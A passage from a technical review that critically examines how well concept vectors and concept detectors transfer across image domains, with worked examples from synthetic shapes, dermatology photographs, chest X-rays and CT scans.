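They also suggest checking a list of concepts before training. A vision-language model compares each picture with every concept on the list, and the check measures how evenly the 100 strongest matches are spread. Ideally, a few concepts fit the picture much better than the rest, which gives a low score. A perfectly even spread would score 4.61. On ImageNet100, sensible concepts scored 3.66, Roman law 4.50 and random strings 4.57. On the bird photographs in CUB, the difference was small, with sensible concepts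 scoring 4.31 and Roman law 4.49. This check can reveal an unsuitable list, but it doesn't test whether the detector for a suitable word responds to the concept the word names.

### How far the error can rise in a new domain

Since class accuracy is a poor guide, Schmalwasser and colleagues look at the detectors' own errors on the target data. Measuring these errors requires concept labels, which the analyst usually lacks, because otherwise she would have fitted her detectors on the target data in the first place. However, there is an upper limit on the error that depends mostly on things she can measure. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009) proved it in *A theory of learning from different domains*:

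target error ≤ source error + ½*D* + *E* + λ

The source error is the share of images from the concept dataset's domain that the detector gets wrong.

*D* is the divergence between the source and target domains. Any two linear detectors disagree on some fraction of source images and some fraction of target images. *D* is twice the largest gap between these two fractions across all pairs of linear detectors, so it ranges from 0 to 2. It ignores differences between the domains that no linear detector could pick up.

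λ measures how well any one detector could serve both domains. It is the sum of the source error and the target error for the detector that makes this sum smallest. If λ is large, no linear detector works well in both domains, and a good result on the source data tells us little about the target.

The analyst estimates *D* from a limited number of images, and *E* allows for this. *E* shrinks as she collects more images, which don't need concept labels.

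To follow the proof with numbers, suppose the best shared detector is wrong on 1% of source images and 2% of target images, so λ is 3%, and our detector is wrong on 2% of source images. The two detectors disagree on a source image only if at least one is wrong, so they disagree on at most 3% of source images. By the definition of *D*, they disagree on at most 3% + ½*D* of target images. Whenever our detector is wrong on a target image, either the shared detector is wrong too or the two disagree. Our target error is therefore at most 2% + 3% + ½*D*, which is the source error plus λ plus ½*D*.

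Calculating *D* exactly would mean searching through all pairs of detectors. The usual shortcut is to train a single linear classifier to tell source images from target images by their activations. If it gets a share ε of new images wrong, the estimate is

*D* ≈ 2(1 − 2ε)

When the network represents the domains identically, the classifier does no better than chance, so ε is 0.5 and the estimate is 0. The estimate is 2 when the classifier makes no errors.

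Photograph collections are often easy to tell apart. With ε = 0.05, the divergence is 1.8 and adds 0.9 to the limit. A detector with a source error of 2% could be wrong on up to 92% of target images, even before we add *E* and λ. Guessing is wrong on half of the images in a balanced set, so this guarantee is useless. The domain classifier would have to be wrong at least 40% of the time to guarantee an accuracy of 80%, even if the source error, *E* and λ were all zero.

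*E* is even worse, because the published formula puts it at about 4 at 95% confidence for a layer with 512 entries and 10,000 images from each domain, although an error rate can't exceed 1. Bringing *E* below 0.1 would take about 30 million images per domain. The shortcut also tends to underestimate *D*, because it considers one detector at a time instead of pairs. Putting its estimate into the formula therefore gives a rough indication rather than a strict upper limit.

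Ben-David and colleagues knew this and used the estimate only for comparison. They trained classifiers to recognise positive and negative reviews of one kind of product, such as books or kitchenware, and tested them on reviews of clothing. The more easily another classifier could tell the original reviews from the clothing reviews, the more errors the sentiment classifier made. The estimate can likewise be useful for ranking concept datasets, even if its values are poor predictions of the error.

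*D* can also be misleadingly high or low. Suppose every target picture has a small watermark. The domain classifier will recognise target pictures perfectly, so *D* is 2, but a *snow* detector that doesn't respond to watermarks works as well as before. Conversely, *D* can be 0 when the concept's meaning has changed, as *football* did between British and American labels. λ is then large, but the analyst can't discover this without labels.

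Under covariate shift, λ can be large even when a concept such as snow keeps its meaning, because a linear detector may be unable to express the correct rule. Schmalwasser and colleagues argue that λ is negligible in this case because the same rule is correct in both domains. But in the earlier example with daylight in one domain and fog in the other, no single linear detector could bring the sum of the two errors below about 0.44.

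### Ten concepts and four places to learn them

The generated pictures come from Elements, a dataset that Nicolson and colleagues designed to test concept vectors. In its simple version, each picture contains four objects. Each object is a square, circle, triangle or plus sign, coloured red, green or blue, with a solid, spotted or striped surface. The program also varies each object's size, brightness and position. Nicolson and colleagues trained small networks to recognise every combination of two or three properties, such as "striped squares" or "spotted red triangles", which makes 69 classes. A network that recognises all of them has to distinguish the ten underlying concepts.

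Schmalwasser and colleagues trained such a network on pictures with several objects and then froze it. Their target domain consists of pictures with only one object, which the bottleneck model must assign to one of 36 classes, one for each combination of colour, shape and texture. They fitted the ten concept detectors on four different datasets:

- **Same domain:** pictures with one object, as in the target.
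- **All objects:** pictures with several objects that all have the concept, for example several red ones.
- **At least one object:** pictures with several objects, of which one or more have the concept.
- **Outside the domain:** visually very different images, such as abstract patterns, that have the same colour or texture.

They also fitted a reference detector for each concept, using the full set of correctly labelled target pictures, and measured the cosine similarity between its vector and each borrowed vector. The table gives averages over the ten concepts. For the last column, they replaced the trained final layer with the correct rule, which combines, for example, *red*, *striped* and *square* into "red striped square".

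| Concept dataset | Similarity to reference | Detector accuracy, source | Detector accuracy, target | Class accuracy, trained final layer | Class accuracy, correct rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same domain | 0.96 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| All objects | 0.97 | 100% | 70% | 100% | 99% |
| At least one object | 0.57 | 82% | 89% | 100% | 85% |
| Outside the domain | 0.47 | 98% | 77% | 100% | 21% |

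The detectors from outside the domain were 98% accurate on their own kind of image but only 77% accurate on the target pictures. Applying the correct rule to their outputs gave the right class only 21% of the time, compared with about 3% for guessing. Yet the bottleneck model that used these detectors classified every target picture correctly, so an analyst without labels for the target concepts would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

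Even at 77%, the borrowed detectors did only 7 points better than if they had always answered "absent". A picture with one object shows only one of the three colours, one of the four shapes and one of the three textures, so that answer would be right 70% of the time on average.

The trained final layer hides wrongly named concept scores because it learns from the class labels and can use a score regardless of its name. If the score named *red* mostly responds to stripes, the layer can give it a large weight for striped classes and still predict them correctly. A counterfactual from this model might then say that a solid square would be striped if it were redder. The correct rule uses each score according to its name and isn't fitted to the labels, so its errors reveal that names are wrong.

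The detectors trained on pictures in which all objects share the concept failed differently. Their vectors were almost identical to the reference vectors (similarity 0.97), and the correct rule reached 99% using their scores. Yet their accuracy on target pictures was 70%, no better than always answering "absent".

The most likely cause is the threshold. Suppose *v* · *z* counts the red objects in a picture. If the positive examples contain four red objects and the negatives none, the fitted threshold will be around 2. A target picture with a single red square has a value of 1, so the detector classifies red as absent. But 1 is still higher than its values for *green* and *blue*, which are 0, so a rule that compares the three colours picks the right one.

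This failure matters little for a post-hoc bottleneck model, which passes on the scores without a threshold. It would be serious for CCE, which would treat red squares as lacking red and could propose making them redder. The analyst can correct the threshold with a few labelled target pictures. She doesn't need labels if she knows, for example, that about a third of the target pictures are red, because she can move the threshold until the detector finds red in a third of them.

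The "at least one object" pictures gave a worse direction but a better threshold than the "all objects" pictures. Their detectors were 89% accurate on the target pictures and 82% accurate on their own test pictures, presumably because red is easier to find when there is only one object. Of the two datasets with several objects, "at least one object" is therefore better for deciding whether a concept is present, while "all objects" is better for comparing concepts and, as far as we can judge from the reference, for the direction.

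But the reference is itself a detector, so even a vector with a similarity of 0.97 to it may be the wrong direction for adding the concept. The researchers could have tested this by adding the reference vector to an activation and comparing the result with a picture that had the concept, but they did not.

Nicolson and colleagues found that the vectors for *red*, *green* and *blue* in their networks pointed partly away from each other, so the vector for *red* represented "red, not green and not blue". That is harmless for a single object, which can only have one colour, but adding this vector to a picture with a red square and a green circle would also remove some of the green. They also trained networks on pictures in which only triangles could be red, deliberately creating the kind of association that one can only suspect in photographs. The detector for *red* then gave higher values to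 triangles than to random pictures, and the detector for *triangle* gave higher values to red objects.

### Ranking concept datasets without labels

Schmalwasser and colleagues then tested whether the estimated divergence predicts how much a detector's performance changes. They paired each of the four datasets as source with every dataset as target, including itself, for 16 pairings. For each pairing, they estimated *D* with a domain classifier and measured the gap between the detectors' errors on source and target. The two had a correlation above 0.9, and both were largest for pairings that involved the images from outside the domain.

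This would help an analyst choose between several concept datasets. She can estimate the divergence between each dataset and her target images without labelling any concepts, and try the closest one first. This comparison complements the test from Ramaswamy and colleagues, which compares the concept dataset with the model's training data.

The correlation comes from only four datasets, though, and the four pairings of a dataset with itself are bound to have a small divergence and a small gap. A test with photographs matched the bird concepts in CUB to concepts in Broden and gave a correlation above 0.85, but two datasets give only four pairings, two of which again compare a dataset with itself.

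How the researchers fitted the detectors may also have strengthened the correlation. They took the positive examples for each concept from the source and the negative examples from the target, because an analyst usually has no labelled positives from the target. If the positives for *red* are abstract patterns and the negatives are single objects on a white background, a detector can separate the two groups by background instead of colour. It will then classify every target picture as lacking red. The more the datasets differ, the better this shortcut works and the worse the detector does on the target. An analyst who takes both positives and negatives from the source avoids this problem, so the divergence may then be less closely related to the error.

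Even the closest borrowed dataset may be worse than a modest number of labelled target images. Ben-David and colleagues found that, when the two kinds of data are combined in the best way, borrowed examples stop helping once there are enough labelled target examples. If λ is small, the number needed is roughly the number of adjustable weights in the detector divided by the square of ½*D*. In their example, with 1,601 weights and a value of 0.715 in place of ½*D*, it was about 3,130 reviews. For a detector on a layer with 512 entries and ½*D* = 0.9, the same formula gives about 630 images. This is only a rule of thumb, since it comes from the same loose bound, but it suggests that borrowing from a very different domain is worthwhile mainly when labelled target images are scarce.

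### When a vision-language model supplies the labels

An analyst can avoid the gap between domains by fitting her detectors directly on target images labeled by a vision-language model. For example, CLIP can score how well each image matches the word "striped". Grounding DINO, which detects objects described in words, can mark where it finds the concept. The analyst can also ask a chatbot that accepts images a yes-or-no question about whether the concept is present.

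Some of these labels will be wrong, and the harm depends on the kind of mistake. Fitting a detector means adjusting its weights until no small change would bring it closer to the labels it was given. Schmalwasser and colleagues asked when a detector fitted to machine-made labels is also as close as possible to the true ones. For the usual linear detectors, this is the case if the average of

(machine label − true label) × *z*

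is zero for every entry of the activation *z*. The average is zero if all the labels are correct. It is also zero if there are mistakes but they are unrelated to anything the network has encoded.

Suppose a layer has two entries, one for boats and one for water, and a vision-language model says "boat" whenever it sees a boat or water. Each of the following four kinds of picture makes up a quarter of the dataset:

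| Picture | Activation | True label for *boat* | Machine label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boat on water | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Boat on land | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Water without a boat | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| Neither | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

The only mistakes are in pictures of water without a boat, so the average for the second entry is ¼ instead of zero. The least-squares linear fit to the machine labels is 0.25 + 0.5*z*₁ + 0.5*z*₂. If values above 0.5 count as "boat present", the detector finds a boat in every picture of open water, as the vision-language model did. More pictures of the same kind would not correct the detector's vector, which points halfway between boats and water. Using this vector to add a "boat" to a street scene will therefore also add water.

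If a quarter of the labels are instead wrong at random, pictures with boats have an average label of 0.75 and pictures without boats 0.25, whether or not there is water. The best fit is 0.25 + 0.5*z*₁. This detector classifies all four kinds of picture correctly, and its vector points towards boats alone. There are as many mistakes as before, but they are unrelated to water, so they cancel out. Strictly speaking, they do not satisfy the condition, because whether a mistake removes or adds the label depends on whether the picture has a boat, but here this only shortens the vector. The mistakes also need many images to cancel out. With a hundred examples, 25 random mistakes could still tilt the detector noticeably.

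Schmalwasser and colleagues compared the two kinds of mistakes on the single-object pictures. They changed 25% of the true labels at random, and separately used labels from CLIP, from DINOv3 with a text encoder, and from Grounding DINO.

| Source of labels | Detector accuracy, target | Class accuracy, trained final layer | Class accuracy, correct rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, 25% changed at random | 98% | 100% | 98% |
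| CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| DINOv3 | 58% | 100% | 78% |
| Grounding DINO | 85% | 100% | 4% |

The detectors were far more accurate than their training labels when the mistakes in those labels were random, but with CLIP and DINOv3 they did worse than always predicting "absent". The trained final layer again hid this difference.

Grounding DINO's labels gave the most accurate detectors of the three but the least accurate class predictions under the correct rule, hardly better than guessing. Grounding DINO labelled *triangle* and *blue* perfectly but often missed the other concepts entirely. Since most concepts are absent from a picture with one object, these misses lower detector accuracy only slightly. But the correct rule depends on which colour, shape and texture are present, and scores learned from such labels contain little of that information. DINOv3 shows the opposite pattern, which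 suggests that its scores often ranked the concepts correctly although the thresholds were wrong.

The vision-language models probably do better on ordinary photographs. Schmalwasser and colleagues attribute Grounding DINO's difficulties to its training on natural images, since here it had to label geometric shapes on a white background. Borrowing labels from a model therefore doesn't remove the gap between domains, because the labelling model must also work on the target images. But the errors of all three models also correlated significantly with the network's activations on the first 50 concepts in CUB, which consists of real photographs. *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, by Debole, Barbiero, Giannini and colleagues (2025), likewise reports that labels from vision-language models can differ considerably from experts' labels, depending on the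 task.

Schmalwasser and colleagues propose using the average strength of this correlation to choose between labelling models. On the single-object pictures it was 0.142 for Grounding DINO, 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3, so they would prefer Grounding DINO. The differences are tiny, and the preferred model is the one whose concepts almost completely failed under the correct rule. The measure also requires true concept labels, which the divergence between domains does not. An analyst could label a small sample to calculate it, but could then use the same sample to test the detectors directly.

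The detectors with random mistakes were 98% accurate, but their vectors had an average similarity of only 0.02 to the reference vectors, so they were nearly perpendicular. By the researchers' definition these detectors are faithful, because they recover the right concepts on the target data. In a counterfactual, however, adding *red* with one of these vectors would change the activation in an almost entirely different direction from the reference vector, much as with the two *sofa* vectors from ADE20k and Pascal.

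## Medical images: concepts carried between datasets and hospitals

Abid and colleagues also applied CCE to two medical classifiers, one for skin conditions and one for chest X-rays. In their animal experiments, they had planted the flaws themselves, so they could check each explanation against a known answer. The medical experiments had no known answer, so a dermatologist and a cardiologist judged whether the explanations made clinical sense.

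### Dark skin, hair and ashcans

The skin classifier was trained on Fitzpatrick 17k, a collection of 16,577 photographs from two online dermatology atlases. Groh, Harris and colleagues (2021) introduced the dataset in *Evaluating Deep Neural Networks Trained on Clinical Images in Dermatology*. Each photograph is labeled with one of 114 conditions, and nearly all also have a label for skin type, from 1 (lightest) to 6 (darkest). The classifier named the right condition 20% of the time, about the same as in Groh and colleagues' own test and well above the 0.9% expected from guessing. Some of its apparent errors may be errors in the labels. A dermatologist who reviewed 504 of the photographs found that 69% clearly showed the labeled condition and 3.4% had the wrong label.

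Abid and colleagues added eight concepts to the 168 everyday ones: dark skin, skin hair, zoom, brightness, contrast and three kinds of blur. They made the blur, brightness and contrast examples with software, and the zoom examples by cropping. For dark skin, they used 25 photographs of the two darkest skin types and 25 of the two lightest. Only the hair concept came from another medical dataset, ISIC, which supplied ten pairs of images.

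The experiment therefore provides little evidence about borrowing medical concepts. The evidence for *skin hair* is one photograph, for which CCE proposed removing hair. One plausible example can't show that concepts can come from a different dataset than the model's training data, although Abid and colleagues cite it as a sign that they can. They could have made the example more convincing by editing the hair out of the photograph and running the classifier again.

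Their main result concerns allergic contact dermatitis. The training data contained 259 photographs of this condition on light skin, 137 on intermediate skin and only 24 on dark skin. CCE explained 24 mistakes on dark skin, and in 23 of them *dark skin type* was among the three concepts with the largest negative scores, meaning that reducing it would have made the correct label more likely. The researchers used 80% of the collection for training, so if 24 dark-skin photographs were used for training, only about six should have been left for testing. It isn't clear where the other mistakes came from.

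The explanation is still plausible. Photographs of allergic contact dermatitis on light skin outnumber those on dark skin by about 11 to 1, compared with 3.6 to 1 in the whole collection, so a classifier could easily learn to treat light skin as a sign of the condition. But CCE can only give a negative score to a concept it detects, and all 24 photographs showed dark skin. To interpret the result, we would need to know how *dark skin type* scores on dark-skin photographs that the classifier gets right, and whether the classifier recognises the condition more often on light skin.

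Such a classifier does not necessarily do worse on dark skin. When Groh and colleagues tested theirs on a random fifth of the photographs, accuracy did not vary systematically with skin type. It was 16% for type 1, 29% for type 5 and 16% for type 6. But when they trained only on types 1 and 2, accuracy fell from 16% on type 3 to 9% on type 6.

CCE also gave some odd explanations for skin photographs, such as *water* and *ashcan*. Abid and colleagues suggest that the vectors for these concepts resemble skin textures that have no concept in the bank. They add that users can easily discard such explanations and improve the bank over time.

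A user can discard *ashcan* because there is obviously no ashcan in the picture. If the detector for *motion blur* were equally wrong, the explanation would sound reasonable and the user would keep it. Discarding only the absurd concepts makes the list look more reliable than it is. It also leaves an incomplete counterfactual, because CCE chooses all the weights together and *ashcan* may have supplied part of the correction. The user should at least remove the concept from the bank and run CCE again, since the other scores may change.

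### X-rays from the side

The second classifier detects pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. It is a DenseNet-121, a standard image network, trained on X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Its AUC was 0.903 on other NIH images but 0.779 on images from Stanford. All the NIH images show the chest from the front or back, whereas some Stanford images are lateral (side) views.

Abid and colleagues used 100 pairs of images to fit detectors for about six clinical concepts, including *lateral view*, *cardiomegaly* (an enlarged heart) and *age under 24*. They then randomly picked 150 lateral Stanford images that the classifier got wrong. *Lateral view* had the largest negative score in all 150.

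This result is weaker than it sounds because every test image was lateral. *Lateral view* was therefore always eligible for a negative score, while competing concepts were eligible only if their detectors found them. For an older patient with a normal heart, hardly any clinical concepts may have been eligible.

The 150 results are also far from independent, for the same reason as in the animal experiments. If CCE again edited the activations just before the network's linear last layer, removing a unit of *lateral view* changes the pneumothorax score by the same amount in every image. The same edit can't both lower the score to correct a false alarm and raise it to correct a missed case, so all 150 mistakes must then have been of one kind, and an edit that helped with one was bound to help with the rest.

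Removing *lateral view* would also make the classifier more confident on many lateral X-rays that it already gets right, if they have the same true label as the mistakes. A high rank for *lateral view* therefore shows how the classifier's score depends on that direction in activation space, but not why the classifier fails on some lateral images and succeeds on others. The paper gives no results for the lateral images that the classifier gets right.

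Comparing the classifier's error rates on lateral and frontal images would be simpler and more informative. If it is wrong on 30% of lateral images and 10% of frontal ones, the view probably matters a great deal. If the rates are 30% and 28%, the view explains very little, even though CCE could still rank it first 150 times. Better still, an analyst could take patients who had both views in the same examination and check whether the classifier gets the frontal image right when it gets the lateral one wrong.

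The researchers who built the classifier offer a rival explanation. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Stronger FDA Approval Standards for AI Medical Devices*, describe training one pneumothorax model at each of three hospitals and testing it at the other two. They attribute the drops in accuracy to differences between the patients and don't mention lateral views. On patients from Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston, the AUC differed between white and Black patients by 0.024 for the model trained there, and by 0.043 and 0.109 for the models trained at the other two hospitals. CCE couldn't have found this difference at Stanford with the concepts Abid and colleagues describe, because race was not among them.

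Neither paper separates the two causes, and both may have contributed. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) provides some indirect evidence that the lateral views may have played a part. Its DenseNet-121 was also trained on NIH images, but the Stanford images were all frontal. Averaged over eight findings, the model's AUC fell from 0.857 to 0.824, a much smaller drop than the pneumothorax classifier's. The comparison is rough because a single finding can behave differently from the average and the labels came from different sources.

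Differences in labelling can even hide a drop in performance. Chapagai and colleagues' classifier had a higher AUC over ten findings on images from Hanoi (0.893) than on its original NIH dataset (0.829). They think this is because panels of radiologists labelled the Vietnamese images, while the NIH labels come from automatic searches of written reports.

### Thresholds, and explanations that look right

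A classifier's thresholds often failed on data from a new hospital even when it still ranked the images well. With thresholds chosen on NIH data, Chapagai and colleagues' DenseNet detected 41% of enlarged hearts at the NIH but only 14% at Stanford. For edema, or fluid in the lungs, the rate fell from 42% to under 1%. Its AUC at Stanford was still above 0.82 for both findings.

Concept detectors can fail in the same way when their threshold comes from another dataset. If a *cardiomegaly* detector misses most enlarged hearts, CCE may propose enlarging them further, just as it could have proposed making red squares redder. A modest sample of labelled images from the new hospital would again be enough to choose a better threshold.

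Chapagai and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether a saliency map can reveal that a particular answer is wrong. They measured how concentrated each map was on the chest, as a sign of anatomical plausibility, and added this measure to an error detector that used the classifier's confidence. This raised the detector's AUC by at most 0.011. For the DenseNet, among findings with similar confidence, more concentrated maps were slightly more often wrong at the NIH but more often right in Hanoi.

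The study tested heat maps and used a formula to judge their plausibility, so concept scores reviewed by doctors may do better. Still, the result is a reason not to rely too much on the clinicians' approval of CCE's explanations. Clinicians can judge whether lateral views or dark skin might confuse a classifier, but not whether they confused this particular one.

Good results on a classifier's own dataset don't guarantee good results on others. *Beyond Benchmark Scores* (2026) reports that five tuberculosis classifiers had a combined AUC of 0.999 on held-out X-rays from their own dataset, but 0.629 on two outside datasets, from Shenzhen and Montgomery. The researchers then removed images that looked suspiciously similar across the datasets and retrained the classifiers. The AUCs on the remaining outside images were 0.733 and 0.678, still far below the result on the classifiers' own dataset.

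### One finding, two datasets

In *Towards generating more interpretable counterfactuals via concept vectors*, Maksudov, Curran and Mileo (2025) compared concept vectors from the NIH and Stanford's CheXpert collections. They used an autoencoder, a network that compresses an X-ray into a list of numbers and reconstructs the image from that list. Adding a concept vector to the list should produce an X-ray with more of the concept, for example a larger heart.

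They fitted each vector on 500 images, half of them with the finding. For atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, they report the following average cosine similarities:

| Comparison | Single vectors | Averaged vectors |
|---|---|---|
| NIH with NIH | 0.27 | 0.97 |
| CheXpert with CheXpert | 0.22 | 0.97 |
| NIH with CheXpert | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| NIH with random vectors | 0.00 | −0.02 |

Maksudov and colleagues conclude that concept vectors are stable and generalise across datasets. They consider even a cosine similarity of 0.10 very high for a space with so many dimensions. That is about three times the typical scatter around zero of similarities between random vectors, but it also corresponds to an angle of 84 degrees, so moving along one vector hardly changes the reading along the other.

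The similarities within each dataset are lower than they look, because they apparently include each vector's comparison with itself. Maksudov and colleagues averaged ten vectors per dataset. If we compare each of ten vectors with all ten, a tenth of the comparisons give exactly 1. If *s* is the average similarity between different vectors, the NIH figure means that

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × *s* = 0.265

which gives *s* ≈ 0.18. For CheXpert, the same calculation gives 0.13. The published standard deviations fit this reading almost exactly.

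So two vectors for atelectasis from the same hospital also have little in common, and most of the disagreement between single vectors comes from the choice of 500 images. Averaging cancels part of this random error. Given the similarities between single vectors, averaging alone should raise the similarity from 0.10 to about 0.42 for the two ten-vector averages, close to the observed 0.41.

We can also estimate what would happen if the researchers averaged an unlimited number of vectors:

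0.10 / √(0.18 × 0.13) ≈ 0.65

This is an angle of about 49 degrees. The two datasets do seem to share a direction for atelectasis, so transfer looks more promising than it would from the 0.10 alone. But more images from the same two sources would not remove the remaining difference. Random error could also explain some of the disagreement between the nearly unrelated vectors from ADE20k and Pascal, since Ramaswamy and colleagues fitted only one vector per concept on each dataset.

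The similarity of 0.97 is harder to explain, because two independent averages of ten NIH vectors should have a similarity of about 0.69. The averages in this comparison probably shared many of the same vectors. If so, 0.97 is weak evidence of stability.

Random vectors are also a weak baseline. Patients with atelectasis are often seriously ill, and their X-rays may show tubes, wires or other diseases. The vectors from the two datasets could therefore be similar because they mostly represent severe illness rather than atelectasis. A better control would be the similarity between the NIH vector for atelectasis and the CheXpert vector for a different finding, such as effusion (fluid around the lung). If that similarity were also about 0.4, the shared direction would not be specific to atelectasis.

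The second test measured whether the vectors change the right part of the picture. Maksudov and colleagues added a vector, marked the pixels that changed most, and compared the marked area with a box that shows where the finding is. The score is the area of overlap divided by the total area the two cover, so 1 is a perfect match. Latent Shift, the comparison method, changes the picture in the direction that most affects a classifier's output.

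| Source of the vector | Enlarged heart | Atelectasis | Effusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH, single vectors | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| NIH, averaged | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| CheXpert, single vectors | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| CheXpert, averaged | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Latent Shift | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.14 |

All the boxes come from NIH images, so only the CheXpert vectors are being tested on a different dataset. For the enlarged heart, using the CheXpert vector instead of the NIH one lowers the score from 0.36 to 0.22, even after averaging. The CheXpert vector still changes roughly the right area. However, the heart is in almost the same place in every X-ray, so any vector that changed the middle of the chest would partly match the box.

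For atelectasis, the scores are too low to show much about transfer, because the NIH vector doesn't locate it correctly in NIH images either. Nodules, which are smaller still, scored 0.0004 with the averaged NIH vector. Maksudov and colleagues suspect that the autoencoder doesn't reproduce small details well enough. They also point out that atelectasis can occur in different parts of the lung, so adding the same vector to every image is a poor way to represent it.

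### Ten channels in a CT scan

*Sparse Concept Channels in Frozen 3D CT Vision Encoders* (Nooralahzadeh, Bogensperger and colleagues, 2026) tests detection at a second hospital more directly. The researchers used Pillar-0, a network pretrained on CT scans and reports, and left its weights unchanged. It turns a chest scan into 1,152 numbers, or channels. For each of 18 findings, they used 600 labelled scans to measure how well each channel alone separates scans with the finding from scans without it. They kept the ten best channels and fitted a detector to them, using the difference between the two groups' average channel values.

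Detectors that used only the ten channels performed about as well as detectors that used all 1,152. On test scans from CT-RATE, the collection that supplied the 600 scans, their average AUC was 0.798, compared with 0.793 for detectors that used every channel. Using only the single best channel for each finding gave an AUC of 0.752.

Without refitting, the ten-channel detectors had an AUC of 0.686 on RadChest-CT, a collection from another hospital. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues write that they retained about 86% of their performance, which is 0.686 divided by 0.798. But guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, so by this measure a detector that had become useless would still retain 63%. It makes more sense to count only the part above 0.5:

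(0.686 − 0.5) / (0.798 − 0.5) ≈ 62%

The table shows the same calculation for the other methods in the study. The supervised layer learned from about 39,000 labelled scans. The text-prompt method compares the scan with phrases that say a finding is present or absent, and needs no labelled scans. Merlin is a network pretrained on abdominal scans.

| Detector | CT-RATE | RadChest-CT | Share of above-chance AUC kept |
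|---|---|---|---|
| Pillar-0, ten channels | 0.798 | 0.686 | 62% |
| Pillar-0, all channels | 0.793 | 0.683 | 62% |
| Pillar-0, supervised layer | 0.833 | 0.713 | 64% |
| Pillar-0, text prompts | 0.682 | 0.634 | 74% |
| Merlin, ten channels | 0.733 | 0.605 | 45% |

Neither using few channels nor training on many more labels affected the transfer. The supervised layer was better at both hospitals but lost about the same share of its performance. Merlin's detectors lost the most, so pretraining on the right part of the body seems to help, though Merlin differs from Pillar-0 in other ways too, and anatomy may not be the only reason. The text prompts lost the least, but they performed worse to begin with and were still worse than the ten-channel detectors at the second hospital.

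These percentages don't isolate the effect of borrowing a detector, because RadChest-CT may be harder and the researchers had to match its 84 labels to the 18 from CT-RATE. To measure that effect, we would need results from a detector trained and tested on RadChest-CT, which the study doesn't report.

The reverse direction allows a fairer comparison. Detectors fitted on RadChest-CT had an AUC of 0.726 on the CT-RATE test scans, compared with 0.798 for detectors fitted on CT-RATE itself. Both were tested on the same scans, so scan difficulty can't explain the difference. The transferred detectors kept 76% of the above-chance AUC, which is still a loss, but a smaller one than the 62% suggests.

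The thresholds again transferred worse than the rankings. When the CT-RATE detectors were used at the second hospital with their original thresholds, their average accuracy fell from 77% to 58%, compared with about 51% for guessing. The detectors could still rank the scans moderately well, but a radiologist who wanted only present-or-absent answers would have got little benefit from them.

In a further experiment relevant to counterfactuals, the researchers set a finding's ten channels to zero and measured how well they could still detect the finding. The AUC fell by only 0.006 on average, although the abstract says that the score "collapses". A detector that used only those ten channels would have fallen to 0.5, so this one must have used others as well. The drop was far smaller for unrelated findings, so the channels are specific to some degree. But Pillar-0 evidently represents the finding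 in other channels too, and an edit that removes it from these ten leaves most of the evidence in the others.

Some findings also share most of their channels. The lists for coronary artery calcium and artery wall calcium have nine of ten channels in common, probably because the two conditions often occur together and look alike. An analyst could hardly remove one from the activation without removing much of the other.

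*CLEAR-HPV* (2026) makes a stronger claim of success, for microscope slides of tumours. The method finds visual patterns in head-and-neck cancers and uses them as concepts to predict whether the tumour carries human papillomavirus (HPV). When the researchers applied the models to cervical cancers, accuracy was about 75%, and about 96% of the tumours classified as HPV-positive really were. However, the great majority of cervical cancers are HPV-positive, so a high figure is easy to reach. The evidence that the concepts kept their meaning is a set of example images in which two of them look much the same as before. This is encouraging, but it doesn't measure how often the concepts are wrong on the new slides.

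### Ranking thousands of concepts

In the CCE experiments, the analyst had to decide in advance which concepts might matter. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (Janizek, Xu and colleagues, 2026) instead tests up to 20,000 common English words and a list of dermatological terms. The method is meant for large multimodal models, which accept text and images and answer in text. The researchers asked such models whether a skin lesion was benign or malignant and looked for concepts that affect the probability of the word "malignant".

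The procedure has five steps:

1. CLIP rates how well each photograph, out of a few hundred, matches each word.
2. The analyst gives the multimodal model each photograph with the question, and records the activation at the end of the prompt in one layer.
3. For each word, a linear regression predicts CLIP's ratings from the activations. Its weights, scaled to length one, are the concept vector.
4. The concept's score is Kim and colleagues' sensitivity *S* for the log-probability of "malignant", averaged over the photographs.
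5. The analyst repeats this on random resamples of the photographs and keeps the words whose scores differ significantly from zero.

The method needs no separate concept dataset because the vectors come from the photographs under study. The match between words and images comes from CLIP, which was trained on other data. The method takes 60 to 90 seconds on one graphics card, and going from 500 words to 20,000 adds only about 8 seconds.

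The significance test corrects for the number of words, but it treats resamples of the same photographs as independent, so an analyst can make a result more significant by drawing more resamples. The direction and size of a score are more informative than its significance.

Janizek and colleagues first tested the method on artificial pictures with known features, such as red or green objects. They fine-tuned models to rely on these features to different degrees and compared the concept scores with the features' true effects. The scores and effects agreed fairly well for six of eight pairs of features (correlations above 0.6), but not for left and right or top and bottom. For two of the six pairs, the expected words didn't work, so the researchers used words from the top of the ranking instead, such as "loops" for empty shapes. This may make the results look somewhat better than they would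 in an audit where the true effects are unknown.

The next test changed a correlation between the training and audit data. For example, a model might recognise pneumonia from cloudy areas in the lungs, but be audited on X-rays from a hospital where most pneumonia patients' images have a certain marker in the corner. The model's answers will correlate with the marker even if the marker has no effect on them. To imitate this, the researchers trained models on pictures in which one feature appeared in 10% of positive and 90% of negative examples, then audited them on pictures in which it appeared in 80% of positive and 20% of negative examples.

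Visual concept ranking correctly found that the feature lowered the probability of "positive" in 92% of 60 models. A method that only correlates CLIP's ratings with the models' answers was right for 18%, but it did slightly better than visual concept ranking when the correlation between the two features stayed the same. Visual concept ranking's advantage comes from the gradient. Its vector still comes from the audit pictures, so a stronger correlation between the features in those pictures could mix them in the vector.

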